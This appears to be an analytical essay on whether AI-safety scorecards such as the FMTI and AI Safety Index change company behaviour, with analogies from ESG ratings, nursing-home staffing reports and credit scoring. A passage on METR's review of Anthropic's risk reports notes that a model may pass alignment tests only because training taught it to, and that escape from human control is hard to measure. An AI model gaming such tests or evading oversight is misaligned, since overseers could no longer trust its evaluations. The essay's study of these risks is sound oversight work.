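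The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument separately in 1981. It assumes that disclosure is free and truthful, that everyone knows the company has the information, and that people are suspicious enough of silence. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough. Those who weren't told a number guessed that it was better than hidden numbers usually were. A scorecard can correct this by setting the score for silence instead of leaving readers to judge it.

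In April 2020, Refinitiv stopped giving any credit for undisclosed data. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* compares companies' scores for the same years under the old and new methods, using a sample of 6,149 companies from around the world. The new method lowered the scores of 86% of them, and the average score fell by 7.8 points out of 100.

Before the change, 40% of the companies that lost more than 10 points had published a sustainability report. Two years later, more than 80% had. The share with a sustainability committee rose from below 40% to 60%. These companies also improved their scores from another rater, S&P Global, and became more likely to answer its surveys. But they did not become more likely to join the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative on responsible business.

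The researchers don't claim that Refinitiv caused this trend, because it had already begun. Companies without a sustainability report also had the most room to improve, and such reports were becoming more common everywhere.

A scoring rule that discourages non-disclosure can give readers more information while moving polluters up the ranking. Companies with high carbon emissions tended to gain from the new method, probably because they already reported a lot about themselves. Those with high emissions relative to their size later reduced that ratio, but the results for their total emissions were not statistically significant.

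The AI Safety Index directly penalises companies that don't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, because answering it is one of the items it scores. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

Full marks on this item could have raised xAI's grade to a D−. xAI scored 0.65 overall and needed 0.7. If reviewers weighted the ten items in the domain equally, full marks for answering would add about 0.07 points to the overall score, and few other steps could add as much for so little work.

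Answering can also reveal weaknesses. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The institute found no information on this point for xAI or Mistral. A reviewer who marks down an admitted gap but gives silent companies the benefit of the doubt would punish OpenAI for its candour. If silence gets the same mark as an admitted gap, the separate credit for answering means that a company that admits a gap scores higher than one that stays silent.

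### Nursing homes and payroll records

Medicare has used self-reports for longer. Since 2008 it has given American nursing homes one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing and measures of residents' health. Inspectors collected the inspection evidence, but the homes supplied the staffing and health data themselves. They reported staffing on a form covering the two weeks before their annual inspection.

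In 2014, Katie Thomas reported in the *New York Times* that the share of nursing homes with four or five stars overall had grown from 37% in 2009 to nearly half in 2013. The homes may have improved, but the self-reported parts of the rating were hard to believe, because nearly two thirds of 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor quality had four or five stars for staffing and health measures.

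In April 2018, Medicare replaced the staffing form with daily payroll records, which it can audit. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the two sources for more than 14,000 nursing homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll records than on the form, and average staffing was 12% lower. The records also showed that a quarter of nursing homes had no registered nurse on at least one day in the last three months of 2017.

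False reports accounted for only part of the difference between the old form and the payroll records. The form covered two weeks when many homes expected an inspector, whereas the payroll records covered every day. A 2019 study of payroll data by Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found that staffing rose around inspections and fell afterwards. A nursing home could therefore fill in the old form truthfully and still mislead readers about the rest of the year. Payroll records also leave out unpaid overtime, which made some homes look worse than they were.

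Medicare also penalised nursing homes that did not provide adequate evidence of their staffing. In July 2018 it gave about one in eleven homes the lowest staffing rating because they had either reported too many days without a registered nurse, failed to submit payroll data or been unable to support the data they submitted.

Nursing homes continued to report many of the health measures themselves, and better staffing records did not make those measures more accurate. Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry used hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 to identify falls that had seriously injured nursing-home residents. The homes had reported only 57.5% of these falls.

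AI companies are in a similar position when outsiders test a model only before its public release, because the company knows when the test will happen and may already be using the model internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally over a set period. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes regular assessments of a whole company as much more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at release.

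### Borrowed credit histories

Stricter evidence requirements can also hurt honest people. In the United States, a cardholder can add someone to a credit card as an "authorised user". The account then usually appears on that person's credit report, and a long record of on-time payments can raise their score even if they never use the card. Parents do this to help their children. In the 2000s, companies also began charging people with poor credit hundreds or thousands of dollars to become authorised users on strangers' cards, a form of "piggybacking".

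In 2007, Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced that the next version of its formula would ignore authorised-user accounts. The change would have ended the trade, but also lowered the scores of people who had built a real record on a family member's card, many of them married women. US rules require lenders that use credit histories to consider accounts a borrower shares with a spouse, and credit reports usually didn't show whether an authorised user was married to the cardholder.

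Fair Isaac reversed its decision the following year. It kept the accounts in the formula and added an undisclosed method for telling real relationships from rented ones. The company has said this greatly reduces the benefit of renting an account. Outsiders can't check how well the method works, and mortgage lenders continued to use older versions of the score for many years.

Federal Reserve economists Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner estimated in 2010 how much people could gain from piggybacking. The gains were largest for people with short credit histories or few accounts, whose scores were based on little other evidence.

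A young AI company can copy its competitors' best clauses into its framework without following them. An assessor could refuse credit for copied text, but that would also penalise companies that copy a good practice and follow it. A better solution is to ask for proof that only a company with the practice can produce, such as the dates of its risk committee's meetings and a list of the decisions the committee changed.

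### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems similar to what its own employees have. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

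All twelve companies that SaferAI rated scored zero on the item for letting outside evaluators publish without interference. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes beyond what the companies had promised, but it would not raise Anthropic's score unless the company wrote it into its framework. In this case, a score based on documents would understate the company's practice.

Even before the new arrangements, reviewers who saw unpublished material had reached different conclusions from the companies. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR drew on non-public information for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. An assessor checking only whether a company had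 published a risk assessment would have given Anthropic full credit.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version but did not have the new employee-like access, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

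The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

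The AI Safety Index includes this kind of monitoring, and its reviewers have to rely on public documents and companies' answers. They gave their Summer 2026 grades before METR's review, so they could not have taken it into account. If the review is right, readers of the public report would tend to grade Anthropic's monitoring too generously.

METR had much more access for two reports it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

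The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone.

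Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

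The critical reviews are some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. They don't weaken the objection that METR lacks authority, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it.

A more basic problem, which Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company's model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass such tests. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test and reported the result correctly, but the result could still be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

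For some items, better access won't help until there is a better test. It can help a lot when the question is simply whether a company did what it promised, such as running an evaluation before release or keeping its monitoring on. A scorecard could then award most of the points on such an item for an auditor's published confirmation, accompanied by a statement of what the company had redacted.

Companies may hesitate to seek that confirmation, because an auditor can also publish criticism. Scorecard reviewers can now count METR's public criticisms against Anthropic, but they have no such record for a company that has never let an auditor in. To avoid rewarding companies that keep auditors out, reviewers would have to assume that uninspected monitoring is at least as weak as the monitoring METR criticised.

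## What AI companies changed after being graded

Scorecards have graded AI companies since October 2023, when the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index appeared. Since then, several companies have published more about their models, and some have written safety policies they previously lacked. New laws and competition could also explain some of these changes, so the clearest evidence of the scorecards' influence comes from changes that only a scorecard's publisher had requested.

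### Three editions of the FMTI

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, a search for the other six |

Bommasani and colleagues kept the same 100 items and the same standards for the 2024 edition, but companies now submitted reports and could include facts they had never published. These new disclosures raised the average score by 14.2 points; without them, the average would have been about 44. The other 7 points of the increase may have come from the six newly included companies, from information the researchers had missed in 2023, or from things companies published between the two editions.

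The FMTI deserves most of the credit for the 14.2 points, because companies published this information in reports the researchers had requested item by item. Wan and colleagues add that companies developed internal processes to prepare the reports.

Companies responded very differently. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one, although the researchers graded each company on the same model as in 2023. AI21 had more room to improve because it started with 25 points, but OpenAI started with 48 and also had plenty of room.

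Much of the new information concerned work the companies had already finished. Several disclosed the computing power and hardware used for their main model, and others stated that they had used no human labour to create training data. Companies could earn these points without building or testing their models differently. Five of the 19 companies the researchers approached did not submit a report, including Cohere and Inflection, which were in the first edition. The average therefore also leaves out some of the companies least willing to take part.

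The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but about two thirds of the drop came from a change in which companies the index covered. Five companies that had averaged 63 points left, and four that averaged about 22 joined. The average for the nine that stayed fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
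| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Wan and colleagues had also replaced many of the items and tightened others, so the losses mix stricter rules with real changes in what companies disclosed. The researchers could separate the two by scoring each company's 2024 disclosures again under the 2025 rules. If $S_{24}$ and $S_{25}$ are the published scores and $S^{*}_{24}$ is the rescored one, then

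$$S_{25} - S_{24} = (S_{25} - S^{*}_{24}) + (S^{*}_{24} - S_{24})$$

The first bracket is the change in the company's disclosures and the second is the effect of the new rules.

A rougher method is to look at items that barely changed, such as those on computing power and energy. In 2024, AI21 disclosed that training its main model had taken $6 \times 10^{23}$ computing operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of this, a real withdrawal that could account for about three of the nine points it lost.

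Stricter rules probably don't explain all of Meta's fall, because Amazon lost only 2 points under the same rules. However, the new items may have suited some companies better than others. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered its score. But Anthropic also stopped submitting one and lost only 5 points.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company could meet the new standards, but the FMTI may have contributed little to that score. IBM, Writer and AI21, which all scored far above the rest, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may want to know where a model's training data came from before they build on it, which would give these companies a reason to be open even if nobody ranked them.

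### Why the largest companies finish mid-table

The 2025 edition covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. In the simple model, this would mean that an extra point matters to them near the bottom of the table but hardly at all above the middle.

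Amazon's and Meta's records both fit this explanation. Amazon came last in 2023 with 12 points, jumped to 41 the next year and has stayed at about that level. Meta led the table in 2023 and then let its score fall to 31, which is still well above the lowest score.

If the ranks were random, all five companies would land in the seven middle places only about once in 60 tries. But the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the scores, and people who look for patterns in a table of 13 companies will often find one. A simpler explanation is that these companies compete for the same customers and guard similar trade secrets, so they might disclose similar amounts even if they ignored the ranking. Anthropic, for example, earned a point on almost every item that OpenAI did, and on some others.

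### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index has graded six companies in every edition.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
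| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

About two thirds of the rise in scores up to December 2025 came between the first two editions, when the rules changed most. The Future of Life Institute cut the list from 42 items in its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) to 33 in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and replaced eight narrow items on safety frameworks with four broad ones from SaferAI. Later editions kept most of the list, so their scores are easier to compare.

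Grades can change even when the list is stable and companies do nothing. OpenAI last updated its safety framework in April 2025, so reviewers graded the same version in the last three editions. They gave OpenAI a C for safety frameworks in July 2025 and a C+ in the next two editions. xAI's framework dates from August 2025, and its grade fell from a D+ in December to a D the following July. The reviewers may have become stricter as models grew more capable, or the grades may have moved because the panel changed.

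Revising a framework did not reliably raise a company's grade. xAI replaced a draft with a finished framework in August 2025 but stayed at a D+. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised the new version for its wider coverage, but the company's grade fell from a C+ to a C.

Z.ai's score fell by 0.49, rose by 0.50 and then fell by 0.24. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), reviewers commended Chinese companies in that edition for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Z.ai may therefore have regained some of its score because reviewers took these practices into account, rather than because it changed anything.

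SaferAI's ratings are hard to compare over time for a similar reason. When SaferAI narrowed them to safety frameworks, a company could lose credit for research it was still doing.

### What companies did about particular items

Individual items are a better guide than overall scores to what companies changed, and the easiest item to interpret is the one on answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. For the scorecard's first edition, only xAI and Zhipu AI engaged with the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred the institute to information they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage.

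OpenAI answered in full for the next edition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so for the third, and Meta for the fourth. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing participation "shows that they care".

This change is mostly due to the Index, because no law requires companies to answer its survey. But answering also became less work, since the first survey had 85 questions and the second had 33. The incentive did not work on every company. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey, but only Meta did, and xAI stopped answering.

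Companies responded more weakly on whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Index that had published its full policy, which it did after press reports about agreements restricting what departing staff could say. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same, and listed this among the improvements that would take "relatively modest effort".

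By December, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and Google DeepMind had described its own in the survey. By the following summer, within a year of the advice to publish, Anthropic had published its policy but the other three companies had not.

Publication is also a poor guide to quality. The Future of Life Institute scored the policies on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously and how quickly they receive an answer. Google's unpublished policy averaged 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7 and slightly above OpenAI's 5.4. Google lost marks for accessibility but did better than Anthropic on how it investigates reports. The survey let reviewers see details that Google had not made public, so the Index may have made companies somewhat more open even where they did not publish their policies.

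Safety frameworks spread more widely. In December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one, although all six companies in the Index had promised at the Seoul summit to do so. A year later, Meta and xAI had published theirs as well. But the companies made these promises seven months before the first grades, so at most the Index reminded them of their commitments. Z.ai still had no framework in July 2026, after failing this domain twice and being repeatedly advised to publish one.

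Outside testing also increased. In July 2025, three of the seven companies reported substantial tests of whether their models could help terrorists, for example to make biological weapons. By December, xAI and Z.ai had disclosed more about their risk assessments, and by the next summer Meta had run more tests, both on its own and with outsiders. Reviewers still doubted the independence of some of this work. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after broad internal use.

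Human uplift trials, by contrast, became less common. In the first edition, reviewers singled out OpenAI's uplift studies for praise. In July 2025, Anthropic was the only company to have run one on biological risks. That December, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's latest assessment did not include one, and by July 2026 none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model under review.

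Like the example company, real companies were more willing to publish documents than to run trials. The comparison is loose, since the Index does not show how much either item adds to the score, and companies have other reasons to skip a trial. A trial with human participants is slow, and the company may have replaced the model by the time it has the results. A company may also assume that a model is dangerous and apply the safeguards without waiting for proof.

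### Weaker promises and higher grades

While companies were adding documents and tests, four of them weakened their promises to stop. The table paraphrases the old and new wording from the Future of Life Institute's evidence. The last column gives each company's grade for safety frameworks in the first and latest editions.

| Company | Earlier promise | Current position | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
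| Anthropic | Pause if its models advance faster than its safeguards | Delay as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead | D+ to B− |
| OpenAI | Deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | D− to C+ |
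| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold | No promise to pause | D− to C |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level and withhold release at the "high" level | Continue with safeguards at both levels | F to C− |

Meta had no framework at the time of the first edition, so it both made and weakened its promise between editions. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would" put work on hold, wrote in the second that its response "may" include doing so, and left the promise out of the third.

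The new items may explain some of the rise in grades, but the last two editions used the same four items for this domain. Between those editions, Anthropic's grade rose from a C+ to a B− and Meta's from a D+ to a C−, even though both companies weakened their promises over the same period. The reviewers had noticed this, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

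Anthropic's new policy also added things that reviewers value. Anthropic now publishes reports on its risks every three to six months, and some of them must go to an outside reviewer. About once a year, it commissions a review of whether it has followed its main procedures. A domain grade combines all of this, so a company can drop a demanding promise and make up for it in the grade with better procedures.

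The choice of items may have made that easier. The first edition had a separate item for "conditional pauses". After the institute adopted SaferAI's broader items, reviewers could still mark a company down for dropping a pause promise, but no item covered only that. If companies without a firm promise to pause had been capped below a B−, Anthropic's improvements elsewhere could not have made up for the lost promise.

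According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic justified its decision by arguing that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that strict safeguards could be counterproductive if Anthropic adopted them regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI's new wording also refers directly to competitors. In mid-2026 both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify.

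These explanations are convenient for the companies but plausible. A long pause could cost a leading AI company far more in sales and investment than a better grade would bring. If so, even a cap might have lowered Anthropic's grade without getting the company to keep its promise.

### Laws, competitors and new managers

New laws are the main alternative explanation for the improvements. The Future of Life Institute itself writes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

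Some of the wording in company frameworks also suggests the influence of laws. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The March 2026 version of Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the new rules uses almost the same numbers. Meta's April 2026 framework lets employees report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risks, a phrase that also appears in SB 53. Scorecard items such as "risk governance" are too general to be recognised in a company's wording, so comparing wording will tend to find the influence of laws and miss that of scorecards.

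SB 53 requires an anonymous channel through which employees can report dangers. The law applied to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Index gave all four the same advice, but only Anthropic published its full policy. Neither the law nor the Index can explain that difference on its own. Either whatever led Anthropic to publish mattered less to the others, or they had stronger reasons to keep their policies private.

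Meta is the best test of the competing explanations, because its overall score rose more than any other company's between the last two editions. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's advice to Meta in December 2025 with what Meta had done by June 2026.

| Advice | What Meta did | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the survey | Completed it | None obvious |
| Make clear who decides on development and release | Gave its Chief AI Officer the power to approve models | SB 53 requires companies to describe their internal governance |
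| Make whistleblower protections more transparent | Described its policy in the survey but did not publish it | SB 53 protects employees who report dangers |
| Carry out broader and more rigorous risk assessments | Ran more tests, both internal and external | SB 53 requires a report on such assessments |

Meta also changed its AI leadership. Reviewers noticed that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted afterwards, and the new managers may have wanted a new framework regardless of the Index's advice. The leadership change, SB 53 and the Index's advice could also have combined. A manager who already had to write a framework for SB 53 could have used the institute's advice as a checklist with almost no extra work.

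Anthropic and OpenAI cite competition as a reason to make their promises conditional, but a company may also publish a policy because its competitor has one. The Future of Life Institute tried to use this pressure when it told four companies to match "OpenAI's transparency standard" instead of just telling them to publish a policy.

### How to trace a scorecard's influence

Bommasani and colleagues note that companies generally don't reveal why they change their behaviour. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His staff deal with the companies directly, so he may well know, but he also benefits if the Index appears influential.

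Mistral publicly disputed the standard behind its failing grade. It told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights. In Mistral's view, its customers should decide which safety controls they need, and letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. A company that rejects the standard has little reason to improve its score unless its customers or regulators take the grade seriously.

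A 2022 study by Kogen used a better method to find out what a ranking changed. It examined the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which ranked 26 of the world's largest internet and telecommunications companies on their privacy and free expression policies. Kogen read the publisher's internal documents and interviewed people involved, including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen concluded that the ranking had a clear influence and that such indexes can be useful to social movements.

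Interviews also have weaknesses. Companies that took a ranking seriously may be more willing to discuss it, and campaigners who used it may overestimate what it achieved. It therefore helps to have several groups' accounts of the same change, along with documents from the time.

Another approach is to compare companies that a publisher has already graded with companies it hasn't. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested those three systems and also tested Amazon's and Kairos's. The gaps in the first three had narrowed considerably, while Amazon's and Kairos's systems had gaps about as large as the first three had a year earlier. General progress in the technology would probably have helped all five, so this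 is good evidence that the first audit had an effect.

The same comparison gives a different result for the FMTI. In 2024, the eight companies that the first edition had graded averaged 58.3 points and the six newcomers averaged 57.5, so having been graded before seems to have made little difference. But the newcomers had volunteered and may already have been unusually open. They could also read the published items before writing their reports, so the first edition could have influenced them without grading them. The two groups would also have responded alike if the researchers' request for a report mattered most.

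The AI Safety Index offers fewer comparisons between graded and ungraded companies, because it already covers most of the leading ones. Mistral had no safety framework when the index added it in 2026, but Z.ai still lacked one after four editions.

Interviews could settle some cases. For Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, an interviewer could ask when staff began preparing a public version, who proposed it and whether they discussed SB 53, press coverage or the Index. If they had already decided to publish before July 2025, the institute's advice that month can't have caused the decision. If a draft from that autumn cited the advice, there would be much stronger evidence that the Index influenced it. The interviewer could then ask Google DeepMind, which received the same advice, why its policy is still private.
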